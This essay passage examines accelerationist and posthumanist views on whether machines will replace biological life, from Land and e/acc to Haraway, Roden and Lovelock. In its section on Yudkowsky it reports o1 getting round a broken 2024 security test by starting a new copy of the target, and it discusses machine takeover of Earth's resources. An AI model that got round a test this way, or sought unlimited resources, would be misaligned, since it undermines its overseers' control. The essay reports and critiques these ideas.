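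The philosopher Keith Ansell Pearson complained that stories like this one disguise human values as laws of nature. As Woodward recounts, he pointed out that evolution doesn't favour complexity as such, because simple organisms often survive better, and that humans might never have evolved if one asteroid had missed the Earth. He also accused Lyotard of crediting capital with an independence it doesn't have. Woodward replies that Ansell Pearson missed Lyotard's irony. But the objections apply to people who tell the story in earnest, as Nick Land did.

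### Land's runaway loop

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. He gave his talk "Meltdown" at a conference there in the spring of 1994, to an audience mostly exhausted by a rave the night before (RealClearBooks, *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, 2026). The text mixes philosophy with science fiction, slang and threats, but Land's argument can be summarized in five steps.

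1. Commerce and industry feed each other. Machines cut costs, and the profits pay for more machines.
2. Wages are a cost, so competition rewards whoever replaces workers. Land calls man "a problem, drag".
3. In time, "markets learn to manufacture intelligence", and the new intelligence improves the machinery that produces it.
4. Governments try to regain control, but they react too slowly, and those that resist fall behind.
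5. The process ends with the "dissolution of the biosphere into the technosphere", and nothing human survives.

Land found encouragement in Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), which asks whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further and "accelerate the process". Deleuze and Guattari were looking for a way out of capitalism, whereas Land sided with capital.

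In his best-known claim, made in 1993, Land described capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from "enemy resources", meaning humanity, according to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*. Taken literally, this puts the effect before its cause. A more sensible reading is that selection produces results that look intended. Eyes look as if they evolved in order to see, and if competition keeps rewarding steps towards machine intelligence, the history of capitalism will look in retrospect like a project to build it. Unlike the literal reading, however, this one doesn't make machine intelligence inevitable, since many lineages never evolved eyes.

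Land's later writing on Bitcoin describes a clearer example of a loop. 421's *Nick Land* quotes his observation that people who use the system for gain automatically strengthen it. Bitcoin pays "miners" in new coins for running the computers that secure the network. A higher price attracts more computers, which make the network harder to attack and so more appealing to buyers. When China banned mining in 2021, about half of the world's mining capacity shut down, yet miners elsewhere made up the loss within roughly six months, just as Land would predict. But in 2022 the community behind Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, replaced mining with another way of securing the network, although mining was profitable. This ended the loop and cut the network's electricity use by more than 99%.

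### What would count against Land

Without the style, Land's claim is that competition for profit will keep making machines more intelligent and more independent of people, and that no human decision can change this for long. "Meltdown" even contains a timetable. It lists the years in which acceleration crosses successive thresholds: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each interval is half as long as the one before, so the series converges on

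1500 + 256 + 128 + 64 + … = 1500 + 512 = 2012.

That year passed without a meltdown. Land may not have meant the dates seriously, and a wrong date doesn't refute the mechanism. But if capital grew for its own sake, one would expect investment to take a rising share of output at the expense of consumption, and it has stayed at around a quarter of world output since the 1970s. Most of what the economy produces still goes to people, directly or through their governments.

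Governments have also stopped profitable technologies. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is slowly recovering. Land could fairly answer that manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and that giving up a refrigerant is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up machine intelligence. It would seriously weaken Land's claim if the major powers held AI below some limit for decades while exceeding it remained profitable. If Land's defenders called even that a temporary delay, their theory would no longer rule anything out.

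The last of the five steps has the least support. Land gives reasons why machines might replace workers, but for the rest of the biosphere he offers only a vision of nanotechnology melting the Earth into an intelligent pulp. An essay in e-flux argues that capitalism encourages people to picture what it will leave behind as a dead world, a bare globe covered in organic dust. Such a planet would be empty rather than synthetic, a difference that Land's imagery makes easy to miss.

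### Noys, the left accelerationists and Brassier

The critic Benjamin Noys gave accelerationism its current name in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), and he meant it as a criticism. There and in *Malign Velocities* (2014), he argued that writers like Land mistake an idealized image of capitalism for how it works. Actual capitalism stagnates and crashes, and it relies on tired, badly paid people whom these writers leave out. Speeding it up would therefore bring more of the same rather than an escape. The bank rescues of 2008 support him, since capital survived that crisis only because states stepped in. But an economy that crashes every decade or so can still automate between crashes, so Noys's objection is stronger against Land's picture of a smooth runaway process than against a long-run trend toward automation.

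Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to keep accelerationism without Land's conclusion. In their 2013 manifesto, they accused him of confusing speed with acceleration. They argued that capitalism moves fast but always in the same direction, so it produces slightly better gadgets with technology that could free people from work. They wanted people to steer progress, an idea for which *Critique of Accelerationism*, a set of notes on an article by Michael Gardiner, quotes the word "navigational". Their view revives Marx's point that machines can serve other purposes under other owners. It also assumes that people can still build the political power to steer, which Land denies. A change of owner would help other species only if the new owners wanted something besides output, because a planned economy can destroy as much habitat as a market can.

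The philosopher Ray Brassier was closer to Land and co-edited his collected writings, *Fanged Noumena* (2011). He agrees with Land that thought need not serve life. In *Nihil Unbound* (2007) he took up Lyotard's example of the Sun's death and argued that the certainty of extinction shows how indifferent the universe is to human meanings. For Brassier this was, in words that Woodward quotes, "not an existential quandary but a speculative opportunity". He was interested in what extinction implies for philosophy now, and did not promote machines as humanity's heirs.

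Brassier set out his disagreement with Land at a London event in 2010. He argued that if impersonal forces do everything, there is nobody to act on the advice to "accelerate". "Meltdown" celebrates "a tactics without a strategy", and Brassier warned that people who give up strategy end up working for those who have one. He has since defended the view that people can use reason to choose goals and remake themselves. His objection shows that Land cannot consistently recommend anything, but it doesn't rule out the process Land described, which could happen without anyone's support.

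### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports. He turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Like Land, it expresses distrust of central control and predicts a "technocapital singularity". It also declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

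Land expected nothing human to survive, whereas e/acc promises a growing civilisation that carries consciousness to the stars, though that consciousness would exist in machines. In a related manifesto, which Kritik Bakis quotes, the investor Marc Andreessen calls for "conscious and deliberate propulsion" to keep the upward spiral going forever.

The main addition to Land is an argument from physics. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the tendency of some matter driven by an outside energy source to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and dissipates more energy. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it into entropy (a measure of how far energy has spread out). It argues that life does this better than rock,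 and that intelligence and markets do it better still, so helping civilisation grow follows the "will of the universe".

### Does the universe favour growth?

The mathematics behind this is sound, but it doesn't support the conclusion. It comes from a theorem by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which in simplified form states that

probability of a process / probability of its exact reverse = e^(ΔS / k),

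where ΔS is the total entropy produced and k is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number. A breaking egg produces so much entropy that nobody will ever see one reassemble itself. In 2013 England applied the same reasoning to things that copy themselves. If g is the rate at which they make copies and δ is the rate at which copies revert to raw material, each copy must produce entropy of at least

ΔS ≥ k × ln(g / δ).

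Anything that multiplies quickly and lasts must therefore dissipate at least a minimum amount of energy. But dissipating more than that doesn't produce more copies, just as an electric heater produces a great deal of entropy without copying itself.

The e/acc argument also requires comparing different futures, but Crooks's formula compares a process only with its own reverse. England's equation for comparing different outcomes includes how easily the system can reach each one, which can outweigh any difference in dissipation. Library books would release a lot of energy if they burned, but they sit on shelves for centuries because nothing lights them. Driven matter also does not always evolve to absorb more energy. In a 2021 experiment with small flapping robots, England and his colleagues found that the robots tended to settle into orderly motions in which their own driving forces jostled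 them less.

Civilisation produces little of Earth's entropy. The planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates it away as heat whether or not anyone lives there. Industry uses 20 terawatts, about one six-thousandth as much. Earth reflects roughly 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, so a dead planet covered in soot would absorb over 40% more and produce about 30% more entropy. Forests are nearly as dark as solar panels, so increasing entropy production is little reason to replace forests with panels. A civilisation that enclosed its star would dissipate far more, but astronomers have not confirmed any examples.

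The founding text treats entropy and "utility" as if they rose together, but a more efficient chip does the same work while producing less heat, and so less entropy. The text also defends free markets by citing the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that populations adapt faster when their members differ more in fitness. But wild species hold far more inherited variety than any market does, and replacing them with a few successful machine designs would destroy most of it.

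Even a correct physical law would not establish what people should want. A reader of the founding text imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is to return her nutrients to the soil. According to a critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, supporters tend to answer this kind of objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless. That reply works only if physics makes the outcome inevitable. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, which welcomes the movement, concedes that explaining how life and consciousness emerge will probably require new physics.

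## Posthumanist writers who reject replacement as the destination

Land and the founders of e/acc were willing to leave biology behind, but most academics who write about the "posthuman" want something else. Critical posthumanism, a school in the humanities, questions the idea that humans stand apart from nature and in charge of it, but doesn't call for machines to replace humans. Its members think the story of machines succeeding organisms rests on a mistaken premise, that the two are opposing sides.

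### Haraway's cyborg

Donna Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist, gave the best-known early version of this argument. In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 2016), first published in 1985, she defined a cyborg as "a hybrid of machine and organism" and argued that everyone already was one. She described three boundaries that had broken down by the late twentieth century.

1. **Human and animal.** Language, tool use and social behaviour no longer convincingly separated people from other species.
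2. **Organism and machine.** Older machines could not move or design themselves. Newer ones blurred the difference between things that develop by themselves and things that somebody designs.
3. **Physical and non-physical.** Microelectronic machines were so small, and their signals so light, that they hardly seemed material.

Haraway called the traditional Western relation between organism and machine a "border war". She wanted people to enjoy confusing the boundaries and to take responsibility for where they drew them. She didn't expect the mixture to be harmless, since the cyborg came out of the military and capitalism. A cyborg world might mean complete control of the planet, or people who no longer feared "their joint kinship with animals and machines". She thought that seeing only one of these possibilities would be badly misleading. She also noted that people suffered to make the apparently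 weightless machines, and mentioned the women who made chips in Asia.

This describes the present well. The industrial economy maintains itself only if people count among its parts, so it is a cyborg in Haraway's sense. But the proportions of a mixture can vary. A pacemaker weighs about 25 grams, so a person who has one is still more than 99.9% organism by weight. A mixture can also lose a component, as in Cairns-Smith's clay scenario, where the organism had two hereditary materials for a time and then lost the clay. A genetic takeover would therefore pass through a hybrid stage, and nobody could tell from the mixture alone whether it would last.

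### Hayles and the body of information

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles recalls that Moravec's story of a surgeon moving a mind into a computer struck her as a nightmare. She wondered how someone so intelligent could believe that a mind would stay the same without its body.

Hayles responds with a history in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). In the 1940s, Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information as distinct from the material that carries it. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence through typed conversation, which left out the body. Wiener suggested that telegraphing a human being was possible in theory. By the time Moravec wrote, a person's identity had also come to be seen as a pattern that could move from one material to another.

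Hayles objects that thought depends on the body that does the thinking. Information always exists in some material, so a mind in a computer would still have a body, though a different one, and would probably think differently as a result. When she says that we "became" posthuman, she mainly means that people have begun to see themselves as information processors, which can happen to someone with no implants. She is also mocking Moravec's prediction of a "postbiological" future.

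Hayles is clearly right that information needs a material, since every file sits on a disk or a chip. Her claim that a mind would change with its material is plausible but harder to assess. A film remains the same film when someone copies it from a disc to a phone, because everything that matters about it is in the pattern, but nobody knows whether this is true of minds. If hormones and heartbeat shape thought, engineers could try to simulate them too, though this would take more resources. So Hayles shows that Moravec assumed something he needed to argue for, but not that uploading is impossible.

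The simpler claim matters more for other organisms. An upload would need a computer, a power supply and the mines and factories behind them, so successors might want land that other organisms live on. Hayles's correction makes this conflict easier to see than the phrase "leaving biology", which suggests that successors would need nothing physical and would leave the Earth free for other life.

Hayles was similarly doubtful about Tierra, asking in an essay on artificial life how anyone could believe that Ray's programs were alive, and even natural, and that only their medium was artificial. Programs differ from bacteria in exactly this respect, because they do not make their own medium.

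### Symbiosis, for now

In her later book, *Bacteria to AI*, Hayles (2025) blames much of the environmental crisis on the belief that human minds entitle people to rule. She separates cognition from consciousness. In an interview (Damiani, 2025, *When We Became Posthuman*), she says that anything alive must take in information, interpret it and act on it, but need not be conscious to do so. Some computers do the same. To show how closely humans depend on other species, she claims that our bodies contain ten times as many nonhuman cells as human ones. Humans do depend on other species, but newer estimates put the numbers of cells about equal.

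Gene editing is one of Hayles's examples of shared cognition. Bacteria store pieces of DNA from viruses that attack them and use these to recognise and destroy the same viruses later, as BSLS's *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI* explains. Scientists adapted this defence to edit genes, so Hayles counts the result as joint work by people and bacteria. She calls the corresponding relation between people and intelligent machines "technosymbiosis" and expects the two to evolve together from now on.

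According to a short account of a single page of *Bacteria to AI* (2025), N. Katherine Hayles finds Lovelock's prediction that intelligent machines will recruit humans to help keep the Earth cool "wistful". She thinks the machines are far more likely to try to exterminate humans as soon as they can.

Critical posthumanists rarely estimate likelihood, and Hayles gives little support for this estimate. She argues that machines would hardly choose people as partners, because people have already heated the planet. That might explain why machines would ignore people, but not why they would take on the effort and risk of exterminating them. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with symbiosis because, as Butler saw, machines that killed the people who repaired them would soon break down. Both of Hayles's claims can be true only if machines eventually learn to maintain themselves. Technosymbiosis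 would then describe the present without settling whether machines eventually replace people.

### Braidotti and life as a whole

Hayles's machines would threaten humans in particular, but the philosopher Rosi Braidotti starts from *zoe*, a Greek word for the life that all living things share. She argues for what the website Critical Posthumanism calls "zoe-centred egalitarianism", which extends equality beyond humans. In *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, Susen (2022) describes her as replacing "species supremacism" with equality between species and with "monistic vitalism", roughly the view that everything is made of one kind of self-organising matter. She has no interest in escaping the body, and in *The Posthuman* she groups transhumanism with "fuzzier new age visions".

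She also dislikes the way people talk about extinction. *“We” May Be in This Together, but We Are Not All Human* describes the present as a convergence of very rapid technological change and the sixth mass extinction. As its title suggests, she objects to warnings that "we" face extinction, because they unite people only through fear and hide how unequally people share the blame and the danger. She told Harvard's Graduate School of Design that many women, colonised people and descendants of slaves ask why they should care about a crisis of humanity when nobody ever considered them fully human. She respects this response but wants people to build something together instead of bonding over pain.

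Braidotti's view gives oaks and bacteria a standing that they lack on Faggella's scale, where worth rises with power and awareness. But if machinery belongs to the same self-organising matter as everything else, it is unclear why a vitalist like Braidotti should value a planet of data centres less than a planet of forests. *There Are No Extinctions in Relations Without Bodies*, an essay in the journal Parse, makes a related criticism of both Braidotti and Haraway. It argues that philosophies that put relations before bodies leave no way to recognise violence, and that celebrating blurred boundaries is especially harmful in a time of extinctions. The thylacine, a marsupial predator, had relations with its prey, its parasites and the farmers who shot it, and those relations ended when the last thylacine died.

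Her objection to extinction talk is about politics, and a fair one. It has no bearing on whether extinction will happen.

### Roden's disconnection thesis

The British philosopher David Roden accepts that people and their technology form a mixture, and asks what it would take for part of it to break away. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) calls this mixture the Wide Human and uses it in his two-part definition of a posthuman. The Wide Human includes everything that depends on the human system and contributes to it, such as people, cities, farm animals, phones and toothbrushes.

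- A *wide descendant* of humanity is anything that results from a technical process that some part of the Wide Human, or an earlier wide descendant, set going. It could be an enhanced person, an upload, an AI or a synthetic organism.
- A wide descendant is *posthuman* if technical alteration has enabled it to leave the Wide Human, or if it descends from something that left in this way.

Roden compares posthumans to animals that have gone feral. He defines them by their independence from people, not by intelligence, a metal body or the loss of some human essence. Existing AI does not qualify because people build it, maintain it and supply its power.

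Roden developed the idea in *Posthuman Life* (2014). In *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), he explains that only agents can qualify, since otherwise every wreck and discarded phone would be posthuman. An agent only has to maintain itself by using its surroundings, and need not be rational or follow social rules. Mirror bacteria that escaped from a laboratory and flourished would arguably meet this standard, although nobody would call them humanity's heirs.

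Roden's requirement of independence from people is close to the first condition for synthetic life to replace biological life, which is that it can sustain itself without organisms. His requirement is weaker, because a machine that burned wild timber could be independent of people and still need trees. Independence and displacement can also each happen without the other.

| Case | Independent of the human system? | What organisms would lose |
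|---|---|---|
| Today's industry | No | Land and habitat |
| Automated companies that still need technicians | No | Humans could lose control |
| Escaped mirror bacteria | Yes | Possibly many species |
| Self-sufficient probes that leave the solar system | Yes | Nothing on Earth |

Roden argues that posthumans are possible, not that they are likely. He says it would be odd if evolution had produced new forms of life throughout the past and technology never did so in the future. The break from humanity could be slow or incomplete.

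### Can anyone call the successors better or worse?

Roden deliberately defines posthumans without specifying what they would be like. Many different technologies could produce them, and nobody could infer their experiences or aims from their independence. He expects a disconnection to be emergent, meaning that nobody could work out its results from the starting conditions or know them before it had run its course. Some posthumans might have experiences but no sense of self, in which case nothing could go well or badly from their own point of view. Roden argues that in the extreme case of an agent able to rewrite any part of its own structure, ordinary ideas of belief and desire could be useless for understanding it.

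If he is right, neither Faggella nor his opponents can know whether a successor would be worthy. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* makes a similar point against Moravec, arguing that a distant lemur-like ancestor could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified in our world. Writers who make a robot future sound attractive are describing what appeals to humans, and robots might value something else entirely.

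But this uncertainty about the successors doesn't extend to the harm of replacing existing life. Killing eight billion people, or starving most of the world's forests of light, would be a terrible harm even if the successors turned out to be wonderful. Someone who favours replacement has to show that the gain outweighs this harm. Roden's argument makes the gain harder to establish, so it counts more heavily against successionists than against their critics.

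Roden concludes, more adventurously, that people have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them. He argues that people ought to evaluate the posthumans their technology may produce, and that they can do so only by seeing them. He considers the objection that people should avoid something so dangerous until its supporters prove it safe. He answers that a very strict rule of this kind would forbid almost every decision, including the decision to give up a technology. A milder rule would apply only when there is some evidence of harm, and he thinks no such evidence will exist until a disconnection is about to happen.

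The case of mirror bacteria counts against that last step. Scientists worked out how the cells might evade immune systems and predators at least a decade before anyone could build one, and most now oppose making them. They identified a serious danger without knowing everything about the organism. Making posthumans is also not a sensible way to learn about them if the experiment could kill the people trying to learn. A trial inside a sealed laboratory would be safer, but anything that relied on the laboratory's power supply would not yet have disconnected.

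### Kirsch's two revolts

The critic Adam Kirsch sees the danger in what people have come to want. In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), he argued that two movements with very different aims both look forward to a world without humans. He called one "Anthropocene antihumanism", after the proposed name for a geological age that humans dominate. Its members see humanity as essentially destructive, and some think nature can recover only if civilisation collapses. The other is transhumanism, whose followers hope that enhanced people, uploads or AI will surpass us.

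In his New Atlantis review, *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, Charles Rubin welcomes the comparison between environmentalists and transhumanists, which he had made himself in 1994. But he points out that some of the environmentalists hope only for the end of modern culture, and that it is unclear whether they have a plan to bring it about. He also rejects Kirsch's suggestion that both movements ask people to sacrifice themselves, since transhumanists promise immortality, new pleasures and more choice.

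The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, a co-author of *Gaia as Solaris*, disputes the comparison in *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He argues that Kirsch misunderstands evolution, in which new forms need not extinguish old ones. Microbes that use oxygen did not wipe out all those that can't tolerate it. Complex cells did not replace bacteria and gave them new places to live. Birds and lizards are still here 66 million years after mammals began to expand. Ćirković says that most transhumanists neither want humanity to die out nor think it must. He adds that a transformed humanity could keep its values, while extinction would end every further choice. He therefore places transhumanism much closer to Kirsch's humanism than to antihumanism.

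Ćirković is right that replacement doesn't follow from the arrival of something more capable, but all his examples are survivors. Several other human species were alive 100,000 years ago, and only ours remains. Ecologists expect that when two species depend on the same scarce resource in the same way, one will usually drive out the other. His examples show only that old forms often continue to exist. Those forms may still lose most of their share, as the microbes that oxygen poisons did. If the same happened to humans and forests, Ćirković's rule would hold, but most people would still call it a disaster.

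He also quotes Robin Hanson's argument that AIs will be our descendants, and that natural selection favours caring for descendants even when they are strange. But selection favoured that care because children carry their parents' genes, and AIs do not carry ours.

Another reason to doubt the symmetry is that the two futures are close to opposites for other species. The antihumanists want humans gone so that the rest of nature can flourish, whereas a transhumanist future might preserve human minds and values while covering the land with the machinery they run on.

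### Blurred words and measurable land

These writers mostly question the words "synthetic", "biological" and "replace", and some of the confusion they point out is real. The bacterium with a synthetic genome is both synthetic and biological, and an economy that includes people is not a machine that could be at war with them. "Replace" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean that people change, lose their position or die. Someone who expects our descendants to be part machine and someone who expects machines to kill everyone may both say that humanity will be replaced, even though they agree on very little.

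Other questions have the same answer whether or not everybody agrees with Haraway that people are cyborgs, because they don't depend on where the line between organism and machine is drawn. Researchers can measure how much sunlit land carries living plants and how much of the world's energy passes through cells. They can also find out whether a group of factories could make all its own parts without human workers.

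Apart from Hayles, who makes a brief prediction, none of these posthumanists says how likely displacement is, and their arguments give little reason to change an estimate based on energy, materials and competition. Blurred boundaries could make displacement harder to notice. If people added machinery to their bodies, farms and forests a little at a time, the share of land with living plants on it could keep falling without a visible moment of replacement.

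## Ways biological and synthetic life could coexist

Synthetic life might displace biological life without driving it extinct. People and machines might form a partnership, as Lovelock hoped, though Hayles found that hope wistful. Machines might also settle elsewhere, merge with organisms or find them worth trading with, or people might keep the machines within limits.

### Machines that need a cool planet

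James Lovelock named *Novacene* (2019) after an age of electronic beings that he predicted. He called these beings cyborgs, though they would contain no flesh. *James Lovelock at 100* (Fisk, 2019) reprints an extract that gives his argument in four steps.

1. The Sun is getting hotter, and organisms keep Earth cool, mainly by removing carbon dioxide from the air.
2. Electronic life could in theory stand 200 °C, but not on a planet with oceans. Above about 50 °C, Earth would become too corrosive for machines as well as for organisms.
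3. Machines will therefore have to keep the planet well below 50 °C.
4. Organic life is the "available mechanism" for doing so, so machines will look after it.

"Gaia will keep the peace," as Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, put it.

The second step is roughly right. By Balbi and Lingam's figures, Earth would begin to lose its oceans at an average temperature of about 57 °C, and machines that stayed would eventually face temperatures like those on Venus.

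The fourth step is much weaker, because machines could cool the planet in other ways. Lovelock's own model, Daisyworld, suggests one. In this 1983 computer simulation, which London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny* describes, black daisies absorb sunlight and white ones reflect it. As the star brightens, white daisies spread and the temperature stays steady. Mirrors can also reflect sunlight, and Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, reports that Lovelock thought cyborgs might cover large areas with them.

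Machines could also take over the removal of carbon dioxide. Volcanoes release very roughly 0.3 billion tonnes of it a year, about 1% of what people emit by burning fossil fuels. If the plants died, machines would have to remove that much each year, minus whatever bare rock still absorbed. They would also have to deal with a very large one-time release from dead vegetation and soils, which together hold more than twice as much carbon as the air.

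Lovelock doubted that silicon life could manage without biological life. The NZ Herald recounts his example of a conifer that stays cooler than a nearby slate roof on a hot day by evaporating water. But evaporation mostly moves heat from the leaves to the air higher up, so it cools the tree far more than the planet.

Machines would have plenty of time to find substitutes, because the Sun brightens by only about 0.01% every million years. Lovelock expected cyborgs to think about 10,000 times as fast as people, so a century would seem like a million years to them.

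Even if the argument worked, it would protect plankton and forests better than people. It is unclear why Gaia would need humans to control the climate, according to the London Review of Books. In Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, Lovelock said that humans contribute intelligence more than metabolism, but his cyborgs would have abundant intelligence of their own.

In *Novacene*, Lovelock predicts that cyborgs will cooperate with organic life for a time and then displace it. He wrote that they would need the organic world "initially at least". Later they might replace plants with photovoltaic equivalents and let oxygen levels fall, and "organic Gaia will probably die". The astrobiologist David Grinspoon told Powell that nobody can know how this will unfold, because such predictions depend on unanswered questions about brains and consciousness.

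### Leaving Earth to the organisms

Lovelock also thought cyborgs might move to Mars, since oxygen is a nuisance to them and Earth has too much water. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal had imagined that scientists and like-minded people, perhaps a tenth of humanity, would replace most of their bodies with machinery and settle in space, leaving Earth to everyone else. He thought space suited them because they would need little oxygen or food, and could eventually do without organic material.

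Everyone else would keep the Earth. It might become "a human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants never noticed. Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. He thought scientists' attachment to humanity and their need for ordinary people's labour and talented children would hold them back, but he expected both obstacles to weaken.

He also wrote that if there were no room for both kinds, the better organised might reduce the others' numbers until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. His "convenient solution" was to colonise space, so this would have to happen before the two sides began competing for the Earth.

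By sparing Earth, a spacefaring civilisation would give up only Earth's small share of the Sun's light. If R is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, that share is

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about half a billionth. A civilisation that used all the remaining light and grew by 2% a year would make up the loss in less than a second. The gap in its collectors would have to follow Earth round its orbit. A permanent gap along the whole orbit would let through about one part in 23,000, treating the Sun as a point, but collectors further out could catch nearly all of that.

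Sparing Earth's land would hold industry back much more at the start than later. Solar panels on all the land would yield 300 times the power that industry uses now, so an owner who spared the land and began building in space with today's power would be about eight doublings behind one who covered it first. If power doubled every year, the delay would be about eight years. Once industry in space had 1,000 times as much power as those panels could supply, covering Earth's land would add only 0.1%.

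Machines might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with its mass. Leaving the Sun intact would therefore mean giving up nearly all the nearby matter. Machines could dismantle the Sun and still keep Earth alive with artificial light, using a minute fraction of the Sun's fuel, but organisms would then depend on them for light. Dismantling the Sun with its own light would take tens of millions of years, so this is a distant problem.

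### Why a low price is not enough

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed the idea that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compared Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the roughly $170 billion then held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault could easily afford to give away $77, but he won't do it just because someone asks; he would have to want to. He would also run out of money after about two billion purchases at that price, and there are far more things than that to buy.

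Yudkowsky's argument assumes that at least one machine would try to take all the sunlight. He argues that companies will keep building more ambitious systems because unambitious ones earn less. His example is OpenAI's o1, which was supposed to break into a computer during a 2024 security test. The target failed to start, so o1 found another way into the test system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but it doesn't show that o1 would seek unlimited energy. But his argument needs only one machine among many to do so, and he adds that an unambitious AI might build an ambitious one to do its work.

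Yudkowsky is right that machines would not spare Earth's sunlight just because they would lose little by doing so, but his conclusion applies only to machines that don't care about Earth at all. If a civilisation set aside a billionth of its resources for living things, that would cover Earth's sunlight twice over, so very slight concern could be enough.

However, machines that cared slightly about people might not care about the rest of the biosphere. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. Supplying that energy with crops that store 1% of the sunlight they receive would take 80 terawatts of sunlight, and Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts. Machines that cared only about people could feed them with less than 0.05% of Earth's sunlight and take the rest from the forests and oceans.

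Machines might spare the biosphere for several reasons. Their builders could give them values that include wild organisms, though those values would have to survive every later redesign. Property law could also protect reserves that people own, as in Hanson's scenario, if machines needed the same law for protection from one another. But the parties to a legal system can exclude others from its protection. European colonists respected one another's property while taking land from Native Americans. Yudkowsky says this land was worth more to the colonists than trade with Native Americans.

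Scientific interest is another possible reason, since machines could not easily recreate the results of four billion years of evolution. Much of that information takes up little space, though. If there are ten million species with an average of a billion letters of DNA each, at two bits a letter, one genome from every species would need

10⁷ × 10⁹ × 2 = 2 × 10¹⁶ bits, or 2,500 terabytes.

That is less than twice the size of the image data for one cubic millimetre of human brain. Genomes don't record how a whale learns its songs or how a forest recovers from fire, so curious machines would want living examples too, but a few islands might be enough for them. Lovelock expected cyborg scientists to exhibit live humans much as Kew Gardens exhibits plants, and Kew covers little more than one square kilometre.

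### What could organisms offer in exchange?

David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to give more reason to expect coexistence. Under this law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while the other needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, the first works 26 hours and the second works 50. If the first makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours, and each still has 30 of both.

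The law assumes that both sides continue to exist and keep their land. It doesn't guarantee that what organisms produce is worth as much as the land they occupy. A solar panel yields about 90 times as much energy per square metre as typical vegetation stores. Ignoring the cost of the panels, a forest could therefore compete only if its products were worth about 90 times as much per joule as electricity. Timber at $100 a cubic metre is worth only about four times as much per joule as electricity at $10 a megawatt-hour.

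Some products of living cells would easily justify the energy used to make them. Enzymes and drugs sell for thousands of times as much per joule, and cells assemble them at room temperature from cheap ingredients. A machine economy might keep microbes to make these products for a very long time. But it would grow them in tanks and select the useful strains, so this trade would protect microbes such as yeast and *E. coli* but not animals such as elephants.

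People could offer labour as long as machines couldn't make all their own parts. They might also sell knowledge, but machines could pay once for a genome or a craftsman's technique and then copy it. Only a continuing service would give machines a lasting reason to keep people alive. People might provide one if machines enjoyed their company, as Lovelock suggested when he compared humans to flowers and pets. They might live well this way, but machines might control whether they had children, as owners usually decide whether their pets breed.

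Wild organisms can't bargain. Even if machines would pay to preserve a marsh, somebody would have to own it and be willing to refuse a better offer for the land.

### Merging into one individual

If organisms and machines became parts of the same living thing, they would not need to trade. In 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that this could happen to humans and AI (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025). They compare it to the major transitions in which separate cells became animals and two microbes became the first complex cell. Humans might supply energy and reproduction while AI handled information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs in AI's influence on whom people meet and marry, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

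According to Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), humans and AI would form a new individual only if the combination reproduced as a unit and passed on its features, so reliance alone would not be enough. Rainey considers three routes to such an individual.

- **Lasting AI systems that don't reproduce.** These could change which people have children, but there would be no lineage of combined individuals.
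- **AI lineages that reproduce.** They could form partnerships with people, as once-independent microbes did with each other.
- **Inherited AI.** Every child would receive an AI derived from the ones its parents used. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that copying the parents' algorithms to the child's device would be enough.

Human-AI partnerships inherited within families would evolve slowly. Ten human generations take about 250 years, and selection on families could have little effect if a company replaced everyone's software every year, because the updates would erase most of what the children had inherited. Rainey also describes a faster possibility, in which a business stores its routines in an AI and copies the AI to new sites, where it recruits new staff. Competition would favour the businesses that copied themselves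 most reliably, and those businesses would keep the staff who followed the AI's routines.

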